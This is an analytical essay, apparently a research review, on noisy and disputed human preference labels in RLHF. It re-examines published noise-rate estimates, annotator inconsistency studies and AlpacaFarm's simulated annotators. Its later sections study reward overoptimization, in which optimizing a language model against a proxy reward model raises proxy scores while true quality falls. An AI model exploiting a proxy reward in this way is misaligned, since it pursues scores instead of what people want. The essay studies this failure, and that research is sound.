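*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* each tabulate "noise rates" for many preference datasets. Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude from their table that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy. A combined version of the two tables shows that very few of the entries measure disagreement between people.

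| Dataset | Human annotators | AI judge | Reward model | Labels flagged by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | 19–37% | 15–34% | – | – |
| Chatbot Arena | – | 22–36% | – | – |
| Reddit summaries | – | 22% | 21.3–27% | – |
| Helpful-harmless | – | About 28–30% | – | 38.97% |
| Meta's helpfulness and safety data | – | About 41% | 35.5–36.8% | – |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | – | – | 26.3% | 47.77% |
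| WebGPT | – | – | 34.8% | – |
| HelpSteer | – | – | – | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | – | – | – | 6.09% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | – | – | – | 1.44% |

The first three columns of figures come from Gao, Alon and Metzler and the last from the optimal-transport paper.

Only the MT-bench entry of 19–37% concerns human annotators. Gao, Alon and Metzler define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the judgement of domain experts, and attribute this range to crowd workers. But 19% and 37% are 100% minus the MT-bench agreement rates of 81% and 63%. The range therefore measures how often two people, mostly graduate students, disagreed with each other, and the two figures differ only in whether ties count.

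The AI-judge and reward-model columns appear to show how often a machine's choice differed from a human label. The 34.8% entry for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, is a reward model's error rate on the WebGPT comparisons, not the rate at which WebGPT's annotators disagreed.

A mismatch between a machine and a human label can also be the human's error. On Reddit summaries, reward models differed from the labels 21–27% of the time, while two of Stiennon and colleagues' labelers differed from each other 28% of the time. The two kinds of error are hard to separate in the InstructGPT results. Its reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% for labelers they had not seen. Written as a noise rate, the first figure would be about 28%, but the labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Even a model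 that always picked the response most labelers preferred would therefore match only 73% to 84% of individual labels, depending on how the disagreement was spread across pairs. The reward model could be choosing the majority's response almost every time or missing it on about 17% of pairs.

The optimal-transport paper reports the percentage of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a program that uses a model's predictions to find labels that look wrong. It didn't compare annotators. The result for Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, 38.97%, is close to the 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, but this seems to be a coincidence.

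The way the paper treats comparisons probably explains the high figure. Its method scores one response at a time, and it lists 321,600 samples for the helpful-harmless data, about twice the 161,000 training comparisons that Gao, Alon and Metzler count. This suggests that each comparison became two samples, one labelled good and the other bad. Some of these labels would look wrong even if every annotator had chosen correctly, because a good response can lose to a better one and a bad response can beat a worse one. For example, if the two responses in each pair were drawn independently from the same pool, a quarter of the winners would be below the pool's median quality and a quarter of the losers above it. A model that perfectly sorted responses into the better and worse halves would then contradict 25% of the labels, and more if the two responses in a pair were usually similar in quality.

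The estimates for the five datasets fit this explanation. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, where the paper uses scores for individual responses, have estimated noise rates between 1% and 6%. The helpful-harmless data and SHP, which derives its preferences from votes on Reddit comments, have far higher rates. The low rates don't show that people agreed, because UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, and for PKU-SafeRLHF the paper uses ratings of how severe a response's harm is, which may be much easier to predict than which of two responses someone will prefer.

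## What annotator disagreement consists of

An agreement rate shows how often annotators differ, but not why. Two annotators may disagree because one misread a response, because they want different things from an assistant, or because they understood the prompt differently.

Random error occurs when an annotator picks a response that they would reject on a more careful reading, for example because they missed a factual mistake. Heterogeneity is a stable difference between annotators, as when one wants short answers and another wants every step explained. Within-annotator inconsistency occurs when one person answers the same comparison differently on different occasions. Random error is one cause, but a person who values both warmth and accuracy may also weigh them differently from day to day without making a mistake.

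Some prompts are underspecified and have no single best answer. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the model to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. Both readings are reasonable. The annotators' instructions can be underspecified too. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

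Shared bias does not show up as disagreement at all, because the annotators who have it agree on the wrong labels.

Researchers can learn something about the cause by asking the same annotator again or by asking more annotators:

| | Same annotator, same pair again | Many more annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Choice sometimes changes | Majority usually finds the response that careful readers prefer |
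| Heterogeneity | Choice stays the same | Vote share shows the size of each group |
| Shifting judgement | Choice sometimes changes | Vote share shows how often each consideration wins |
| Underspecified question | Choice stays the same if the annotator keeps the same reading | Vote share shows how common each reading is |
| Shared bias | Choice stays the same | Majority stays wrong |

### Two populations with the same agreement rate

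Suppose in every pair, most people prefer one of the two responses. In a careless population, everyone has this preference, but each person picks the other response by mistake 18% of the time. In a divided population, nobody makes mistakes, but the same 18% of people always prefer the response that the rest reject.

Two careless people agree on a pair when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70.5%. In the divided population, two people drawn at random have the same probability of belonging to the same group, so they agree equally often.

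Asking the same person the same question twice distinguishes the two populations. A careless person gives the same answer both times only 70.5% of the time, while a person in the divided population always does. Collecting more votes on each pair from new people drawn at random doesn't help, because each vote has an 82% chance of going to the usual favourite in both populations. Splits of 4–1 or 3–2 are therefore equally common in each.

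A reward model trained on one label per pair, without annotator identities, can't distinguish the careless population from the divided one either. In both cases the favourite wins 82% of the time, so the model learns a reward gap of log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. But a language model that always produced the favourite would satisfy everyone in the careless population and only 82% of the divided one.

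Annotator identities would show the difference even without repeated questions. Any two people in the divided population agree on every pair or on none, whereas two careless people agree on about 70% of the pairs they both label. Developers lose this information when they pool the labels.

### Do annotators repeat their own judgements?

Few preference datasets include the same question twice for the same person, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. For PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four models' responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as scores from 1 to 100. On later turns, the participant rated two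 responses from the model they had scored highest. For PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. They set the threshold for a similar pair at 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. If an annotator's scores for such a pair differed by at least 15 points, they called the scores inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

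The PRISM figure does not show that people contradict themselves more than half the time, because the test requires only the prompts to be similar, while each score is for a response. One model can answer a prompt well and another badly, and an annotator should then score the two responses differently.

Such comparisons probably make up most of the data behind the median. The main table lists only 683 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 136 (20%) were inconsistent. A robustness check in the appendix uses 43,933 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent, a rate close to the median. That is about 31 pairs for each of 1,396 annotators. The study asked participants to hold six conversations, and rating four responses to each opening prompt would give a participant 36 pairs of scores for identical prompts. There is no other obvious source of so many near-identical prompts.

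The inconsistency rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the similarity threshold is 0.6 or 1. If the test measured how reliably people judge the same thing, inconsistency should fall as the prompts become more alike.

In the smaller set, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs have identical prompts, but only 65 also have identical responses, and in 44 of those the same model wrote both. One annotator saw a model answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Across the 44 cases, the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often annotators contradict themselves on identical text. The slider scores may also exaggerate changes of opinion, since a greeting can look mediocre beside a better one and excellent beside a worse one.

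The team sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, answers with no real preference behind them, mostly because they could not imagine anyone having a stable opinion about a greeting or a simple factual answer. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. The team attributed four cases to inattention or confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. They acknowledge that these are their own interpretations, and they didn't ask the annotators for their reasons.

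All 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs were not equivalent. In one of the four, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while the other asks about pupils' personal details more broadly. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences that the headline test counts as inconsistent were in the direction the researchers considered correct.

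The three pairs they considered equivalent are a better test. Annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 5% for two harmless questions about bank executives to 24% for two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems. Wording can therefore change a harm rating, but these scores don't measure how often people reverse a choice between two responses.

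*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people repeat such choices. Participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

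Some of the changes may have been from a preference to "about the same". If all of them were reversals, the formula for independent errors would give an error rate of 20%, and two people with identical tastes would agree only 68% of the time. Other studies report similar rates of agreement between different people, so unreliable judgements could account for all the disagreement in a typical dataset. The test is too small to establish this, with only ten people and a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

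### What the disputed responses differ in

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen pairs of responses that annotators had disagreed about from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and developed a list of causes. The list has ten causes in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, agreeing with a kappa of just under 0.6.

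| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
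| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains its larger share of disputes about refusals. With a hundred pairs, a share near 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than "simple noise". Their categories make this plausible but can't establish it, because none of them covers careless annotators. The last row covers only mistakes made by the language models. If someone clicked the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short response, a researcher reading it later could easily attribute the disagreement to length.

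The number of disputed pairs also doesn't show how much of the disagreement is random error. Four annotators who each erred at random on 15% of pairs would split on 48% of them, more than the 39% of MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues count as disputed. Random error is a less convincing explanation for pairs on which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people failed to repeat even their strong preferences about a quarter of the time.

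### Reward models on disputed pairs

In theory, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to individual votes should assign a small reward gap to a pair of responses that annotators disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, some on majority labels and others on every annotator's label. The reward gaps were about as large on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

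The researchers then checked whether a small gap could identify pairs with significant preferences on both sides. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen one without such a dispute, so guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two larger public reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49 on MultiPref.

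Majority labels naturally hide disputes, since a 3–1 vote becomes a plain win. But training on every vote hardly changed the scores.

Zhang and colleagues did better with models that predict a range of rewards for each response. One estimates the average reward and its spread, and learns from the full distribution of annotators' votes. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual choices as accurately as the standard models. These scores are modest, but they show that the text of a response contains some information about whether people will disagree over it.

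### Minorities who differ on one feature

The divided population above was artificial in that its minority rejected the majority's choice on every pair, including pairs where one response was wrong. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' categories, a more realistic minority would share most of the majority's preferences but want shorter answers or fewer lists.

Suppose half the pairs in a dataset differ only in length and the other half only in accuracy. Everyone prefers accurate responses, but 64% of people prefer long responses and 36% prefer short ones. Overall, 18% of labels go against the majority, as they do in the careless and divided populations. On average, two people agree on 54% of the length pairs and all of the accuracy pairs, or 77% overall.

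A reward model that predicted these vote shares correctly would also differ from one trained on careless labels. With careless annotators, the longer response wins 82% of the length pairs and the accurate response wins 82% of the accuracy pairs, so each feature is worth about 1.5 units of reward. If their effects add up, a long, inaccurate response scores the same as a short, accurate one. With the minority who prefer short answers, length is worth only log(0.64/0.36), or about 0.6, while the reward for accuracy grows throughout training because the accurate response wins every accuracy pair. Best-of-n would therefore choose the short, accurate response over the long, inaccurate one.

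Random errors at a uniform rate pull every vote share towards 50% but keep the shares in the same order. A minority of annotators who differ from the rest only in preferring shorter responses reduces the reward for length but not the reward for accuracy. If that minority became a majority, the reward model would start to favour short responses. Flipping labels at random cannot imitate this, so it matters that AlpacaFarm both varied its simulated annotators and, separately, flipped their labels.

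### Error to remove or information to keep

Many developers treat disagreement as a defect in the data, and *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* lists it as one of two reasons reward models are imperfect. Some disagreement clearly is a defect. One PRISM annotator gave scores of both 91 and 50 to a response that merely repeated the user's message, and nobody would want a model to learn from the 91. When annotators share a standard but sometimes misapply it, removing the errors brings the labels closer to what the annotators want.

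*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* shows that a reward model can learn a distorted ranking even from an ideal annotator, which limits what reducing disagreement can achieve. Its toy problem has eight prompts and eight possible responses, with one correct response per prompt. For each prompt, the annotator compared the correct response with two random alternatives. The learned ranking was distorted partly because the other five responses to each prompt never appeared in a comparison.

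The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when people have different needs or values. Majority labels on safety refusals show what most annotators would accept, but not how many object. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences still differ when the prompt is the same. Their participants included seven religious and seven non-religious people who had all asked whether God exists.

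It is less clear how much of this information a model can use. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years for a blind test of four models. One model had been fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences, and another also learned a separate representation of each participant's preferences. Participants preferred these two models to the others, a generic model and one given personal information in its prompt, but the individual model was only marginally better than the pooled one. Stable individual tastes may add little to what people have in common. Alternatively, the model may have had too few ratings to learn from (fewer than 50 per person), or participants' tastes may have changed in the two years.

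Filtering out unreliable annotators can also remove a viewpoint from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Keeping only the more consistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But for this analysis, they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. By this measure, someone who rates every prompt about privacy as extremely harmful is perfectly consistent, while someone who separates mild requests from dangerous ones is less so. The filter may therefore have favoured strict annotators over those who distinguished between prompts.

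## The AlpacaFarm experiment with simulated annotators

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could develop RLHF methods without paying for human labels at every step. Prompted language models choose between responses in place of crowdworkers, and researchers then use the best method to train a model on human labels. This works only if methods behave in the simulation as they do with people, and they did not when the annotator was a single GPT-4 prompt. Models trained on human labels got worse after a certain amount of optimization, while models trained on GPT-4's labels kept improving. The decline appeared in the simulation when the team drew labels from 13 different annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

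### The starting model and the crowdworkers

The experiments start from LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which the team fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. This model then wrote two responses to each of 10,000 other instructions, and annotators chose the better response in each pair. Another 20,000 instructions, without labels, served as prompts for PPO.

The human annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. To screen them, the five student authors labelled a shared set of pairs and made a test from 25 on which most of them agreed. Of the 34 people who took the test, the team hired the 16 who matched the authors' answers more than 70% of the time. (The paper's limitations section mentions 13 crowdworkers and doesn't explain the difference.) The team later dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time,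 which is what random clicking would produce. An unfiltered group would probably have disagreed more.

The guidelines listed helpfulness, natural language and accuracy as criteria but left the final decision to the annotators' own judgement and preference, so some of their disagreement was probably a matter of taste. Annotators could also mark a response as only slightly better, and did so for about 18% of the pairs. Some pairs differed only in punctuation. The team counted a slight preference as an ordinary win when training the reward model.

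### Thirteen annotators and a coin toss

Of the 13 simulated annotators, five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Annotators that share a model differ mainly in their prompts, which vary in the number of worked examples, the output format and how many pairs the model judges at once. One GPT-4 annotator is prompted to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. All 13 run at a sampling temperature of 1.0, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. The team randomized the order of the two responses because the models often favoured whichever came first.

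ChatGPT often gave answers the software could not use, such as "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences". The team made words like "neither" less likely and, for some prompts, asked for the choice as a true-or-false value. Like the crowdworkers, who could not call a tie, ChatGPT then had to pick one answer in some cases where it would otherwise have expressed no preference.

To add noise, AlpacaFarm replaced about half of the pool's training labels with random ones. Half of the random labels match the ones they replace, so about 25% of the labels end up flipped. Random labels don't require a model call, so this also halves the cost, from $12 to $6 per 1,000 labels. The equivalent human labels cost $300.

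AlpacaFarm used different models and prompts to imitate disagreement between people, and random flips to imitate one person's inconsistency. These methods don't fully separate the two, because sampling at temperature 1.0 already makes a single simulated annotator inconsistent, and random flips also make different annotators disagree more often.

For contrast, AlpacaFarm used one GPT-4 prompt from the pool at temperature 0, where the model always gives its most probable answer. This annotator should therefore give a pair the same label nearly every time.

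Agreement with people does not distinguish these annotators well. The pool without flips agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, a held-out crowdworker on 66%, and one of the GPT-4 prompts on 68%. Replacing half the pool's labels with coin tosses should lower its agreement to about 57.5% (half of 65% plus half of 50%). Dubois and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the noisy pool less faithful to people, because the flips favour neither response and leave the underlying preference unchanged. The flips do preserve the direction of the average preference, but each label carries less information about it.

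### Win rates as optimization increases

The team trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized against it using PPO, best-of-n, and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the language model on the responses that best-of-n selects. To measure quality, judges compared the resulting models' answers to 805 instructions with answers from Davinci003.

| Labels that trained the reward model | Judge of the win rate | Win rate as the proxy reward rose |
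|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Rose, then fell |
| Pool with 25% flips | Pool without flips | Rose, then fell |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | The same GPT-4 prompt | Kept rising |

PPO ran for up to 390 steps, but its win rate peaked after 40 to 80 steps and then declined, both with human labels and in the noisy simulation. Each step used 512 responses, so the peak came after one or two passes through the 20,000 instructions. At its best, PPO with human labels raised the win rate judged by humans from 44% to 55%.

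The missing decline would have misled anyone who used the single GPT-4 prompt to choose a method. In that simulation, best-of-n with 1,024 samples was much better than PPO, but PPO did best with human labels. The noisy simulation ranked methods much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across all the systems compared and 0.94 across those the team trained. This supports using AlpacaFarm to choose methods, but a simulation can rank methods correctly even if performance declines for a different reason than in the human experiment.

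It is unclear how far the human win rate fell for best-of-n. One table in the paper gives best-of-1,024 a human win rate of 50.7%, while another gives best-of-16 a rate of 51%. If both values of n are right, the win rate barely fell between 16 and 1,024 samples. More likely, both entries report the same measurement at n = 16, because the paper puts the best value of n at around 16 and lists response lengths for human-label best-of-n only at 4, 16 and 128. The win rates have standard errors of about 1.75 percentage points. If the errors are independent, two win rates on a curve must differ by about five percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

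### How variable the labels were

Dubois and colleagues hypothesized that variable labels partly cause overoptimization. To support this, they compared the annotator variance of each label source, which is how often a held-out annotation differs from the majority of three others.

| Source of labels | Annotator variance | Agreement between two annotations (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 85–90% |
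| Pool without flips | 0.26 | 68–74% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 61–65% |
| Pool with 25% flips | 0.43 | 55–57% |

The last column converts the variance into the more familiar agreement rate between two annotations of the same pair. If every vote goes to the usual favourite with probability p, the majority of three votes picks the favourite with probability m = 3p² − 2p³, and a fourth vote differs from that majority with probability p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m. For the crowdworkers, a variance of 0.35 gives p = 0.73, so two of them would agree on about 61% of pairs. If they all agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the same variance would give 65% agreement. The true rate should be between these figures, which puts AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers near the bottom of the range for preference datasets.

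The human variance and the 66% agreement rate both come from comparing a held-out crowdworker with the majority of three others. The variance is therefore the remaining share of pairs, where the two disagree. The paper gives it as 0.34 in one place and 0.35 in another.

Dubois and colleagues describe the simulated pool's variances, 0.26 without label flips and 0.43 with them, as close to the human variance of 0.35. But the labels that trained the reward model came from the pool with flips, which was more variable than the crowdworkers. Two of that pool's labels for the same pair agree only slightly more than half the time.

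The comparison fits their hypothesis, since the two sources that led to a decline were more variable than the one that did not. But with only three sources, many other differences between them could explain the result. For example, GPT-4 is a stronger model than most of those in the pool, and crowdworkers' preferences differ from both.

### Separating the flips from the varied annotators

A further experiment in the paper's appendix varies the choice of annotators and the label flipping separately. The team trained reward models on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and from the pool, with and without 25% of the labels flipped, and used each model for best-of-n sampling with n between 1 and 1,024.

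| | No flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | Kept rising (variance 0.10) | Fell after a peak (variance about 0.36–0.38, calculated) |
| Pool of 13 annotators | Kept rising (variance 0.26) | Fell after a peak (variance 0.43) |

Flipping labels produced a decline even with a single annotator, while varying the annotators alone did not. In its appendix, AlpacaFarm therefore attributes most of the effect to label noise and calls it the most crucial ingredient.

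The ablation suggests that noise alone was enough to produce the decline. This conflicts with how the main text introduces the result, where Dubois and colleagues write that randomizing over different annotators and injecting noise is needed to match the behaviour of human data.

The main text's summary of the ablation also differs between versions. In the version published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Dubois and colleagues write that label noise provides "the majority of the benefit for inducing overoptimization". In a later revision, they call the effect "strongest when using both label noise and 13 annotators" and add that it "also seems present" with label noise alone. The appendix has the stronger wording in both versions. These statements are compatible, but in the revision they give the varied annotators a larger role and are less certain that noise alone is enough.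 In slides from an October 2023 talk, they go further than in either version and make an unqualified claim about people: "Noisy human feedback leads to reward over-optimization".

The ablation also leaves it unclear whether flips matter because they are random or because they add variability. Replacing one GPT-4 prompt with the pool raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.26, while adding flips to the GPT-4 prompt should raise it to between 0.36 and 0.38. The two conditions that declined are therefore the two with the highest variance. A pool of annotators with stronger and more varied preferences might have produced a decline without flips.

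The 13 annotators were less varied than their number suggests. Their agreement rates fall into three clusters, one for each underlying model, and changing the prompt mattered less than changing the model. Only two annotators had explicit instructions to favour opposite kinds of response. The ablation is therefore a weak test of heterogeneity, and its result may not apply to people who want different things from an assistant.

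### A flip rate chosen because it worked

The team also tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. The decline grew roughly in line with the flip rate. They chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the decline.

The team adjusted the label noise until the simulation showed a decline, so the match with human data is weaker evidence about what caused the human result. If they had instead measured how often crowdworkers err, flipped that share of labels and then seen a decline, the simulation would have predicted the human result. The experiment still shows that flipping 25% of labels is enough to cause overoptimization in this setting, but it cannot show that the human curve fell for the same reason, particularly since other simulations have produced overoptimization with noiseless labels.

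Flipping about 12% to 15% of the pool's labels, instead of 25%, would have raised its variance from 0.26 to the human 0.35. The rate is about 12% if votes go to the usual favourite with the same probability on every pair, and about 15% if the annotators agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the others. At a flip rate of 25%, the same calculation gives a variance of 0.42 to 0.43, close to the reported 0.43.

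Both estimates are below 17.5%, the rate at which the team saw no decline. If the team added those flips to the pool, its variance would have been between 0.37 and 0.39, above the crowdworkers' 0.35. In that case, labels at least as variable as the human ones did not cause overoptimization in the simulation, so something other than the amount of variability must have contributed to the decline with human labels.

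However, the paper doesn't specify which annotators the sweep used. If it added flips to the single GPT-4 prompt, a 17.5% flip rate would give a variance of only 0.28 to 0.30. The human variance would then fall between a condition that did not decline and one that did, which fits the hypothesis much better. Each curve in the sweep also comes from a single reward model, so a different random set of flips might have moved the threshold.

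The flips are meant to represent a person's own inconsistency, but 25% is a high rate for that. If each answer had a 25% chance of being flipped, someone who otherwise always gave the same answer would repeat a choice only 62.5% of the time. In the small repeat test with ChatGPT users described in the previous section, the figure was 68%. Measuring the inconsistency of AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers directly would have required showing them some of the same pairs twice.

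Random flips also corrupt clear pairs as often as close ones, whereas the crowdworkers probably disagreed most on close pairs, such as those that differed only in punctuation. Two sources of labels with the same variance can therefore give a reward model quite different information about which responses are clearly bad.

### Different judges for different curves

The main comparison changed both the training labels and the judge of the win rate. Crowdworkers judged the models trained on human labels, while GPT-4 judged the models trained on its own single-prompt labels, using that same prompt. The rising GPT-4 curve therefore shows that GPT-4 continued to rate the more heavily optimized responses higher. Crowdworkers might have judged those same responses to be getting worse, especially if the reward model had learned to favour a feature that only GPT-4 rated highly.

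The ablation used the GPT-4 prompt to judge both curves based on its labels, with and without flips, and the pool without flips to judge the other two. Adding flips therefore changed the training labels but not the judge. This is the best-controlled comparison in the experiment and supports the claim that flips caused the decline.

The remark that noise and varied annotators together had the strongest effect is less well supported, because it compares win-rate curves from different judges. A more variable judge pulls all win rates towards 50%, so equal declines in quality can produce different declines in win rate. Having one judge score all four sets of responses would easily have removed this problem.

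The ablation also lacks a condition with fewer labels. Randomly flipping labels reduces the useful information in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, and a smaller dataset with no flips might have led to the same decline. It is therefore unclear whether random errors do harm beyond this loss of information.

### How far the optimization went

The two "no decline" results in the ablation hold only up to n = 1,024, which is about 5.9 nats from the starting model by the formula in the first section. A curve that is still rising at that point might turn down later, but checking would take nearly three times as many samples for each further nat. The talk slides describe GPT-4 labels more cautiously, as causing "little to no overfitting", while the paper reports no overoptimization.

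In the main comparison, PPO and expert iteration also kept improving with the single GPT-4 prompt, which adds some support to the ablation result. The ablation tested the pool without flips only with best-of-n. PPO can make a model frequently write responses that the starting model would almost never write, so it could have exposed weaknesses in that reward model that best-of-n missed.

PPO also used different penalties for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient β of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. The team tuned the two values separately because the reward models produced scores on different scales. Label flips contribute to this difference in scale. If 25% of labels are flipped at random, even a response that everyone prefers wins only 75% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Without flips, the gap for such a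 pair has no fixed limit.

So the proxy reward doesn't show which set of models was optimized more. In the paper's plots, average rewards span roughly two units with GPT-4 labels, one unit with human labels and three-quarters of a unit with the noisy pool, so a gain of half a unit means something different in each case. Plotting the win rates against KL distance would have made the curves for each method easier to compare.

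Response lengths suggest that the declines with human and simulated annotators may also have been different failures. With human labels, PPO responses averaged 683 characters after 40 steps, 624 after 80 and 496 after 200. With the noisy simulated pool, they grew from 638 characters after 20 steps to 863 after 80. Length was therefore changing in opposite directions when the win rates in both experiments were near or past their peak, although the steps do not match exactly and length is only one feature of a response.

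### Testing the simulated models on people

Dubois and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to judge models trained entirely on simulated labels.

| Model | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on labels from the noisy pool | 43% |

Training on GPT-4's labels raised the human win rate by six points, while training on the noisy pool's labels had no measurable benefit. If each result comes from the usual 805 instructions, the seven-point difference between the two PPO models is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues see a trade-off in which simulators that reproduce human overoptimization more faithfully train worse models. They also warn, in their announcement of the project, that this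 kind of transfer from simulated to human judges can be brittle.

The test doesn't show whether overoptimization caused the difference. It includes only one checkpoint from each simulated run, step 40 for the noisy pool and step 30 for GPT-4, so it can't show whether human win rates rose and then fell during training. The noisy pool also differed from the GPT-4 prompt by including both weaker models and flipped labels. A PPO model trained on the pool's labels without flips would have shown how much each contributed.

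When the simulated judges evaluated the model trained on the noisy pool's labels, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. This gain was about as large as the one crowdworkers found from PPO on human labels, but crowdworkers found no such gain when they judged the model from the simulation. Training with a reward model based on the pool's labels could therefore lead to responses that the pool rated higher but people did not.

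This happened even though the pool's overall preferences seemed close to the crowdworkers'. The paper measures the difference, which it calls bias, by comparing the majority vote of four simulated annotators with that of four humans. The two majorities differed on 38% of pairs for the pool without flips, 35% for the pool with flips and 33% for one of the best GPT-4 prompts. The crowdworkers' own variance implies that even two separate groups of four crowdworkers would differ on 29% to 35% of pairs. The estimates seem imprecise, since adding random flips should not bring the pool closer to the crowdworkers.

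Agreement on ordinary pairs thus poorly predicts what happens after optimization. The pairs in the bias test came from ordinary sampling, whereas PPO shifts outputs toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including features on which people and simulated annotators differ. The crowdworkers' labels were also noisy, with a variance of 0.35, but 10,000 of them still contained enough information for PPO to gain 11 points with human judges before the decline began.

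## Overoptimization in other simulations, with and without label noise

In AlpacaFarm's simulation, heavy optimization made models worse only when some of the labels were random. An earlier simulation produced the same kind of decline without random label errors, so overoptimization does not require label noise. The decline was easier to see when a later experiment added random label flips to that earlier design. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used much weaker language models than current ones, so their exact numbers may not carry over. Tests from 2025 and 2026 use newer models but measure overoptimization less directly.

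### A decline with error-free labels

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human annotators with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses, and they always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10,000 for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and PPO, and used the gold model to check the results.

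These labels were noiseless. The same pair would always get the same label, and a pair with nearly equal gold scores got as firm a label as a pair with very different ones. The team also tried drawing each label at random according to the gold model's confidence, but dropped this method because the results were noisier. The paper therefore doesn't compare overoptimization with and without label noise. The gold model had learned from labelers who agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Any errors it learned from them counted as correct, because the same model also scored the results.

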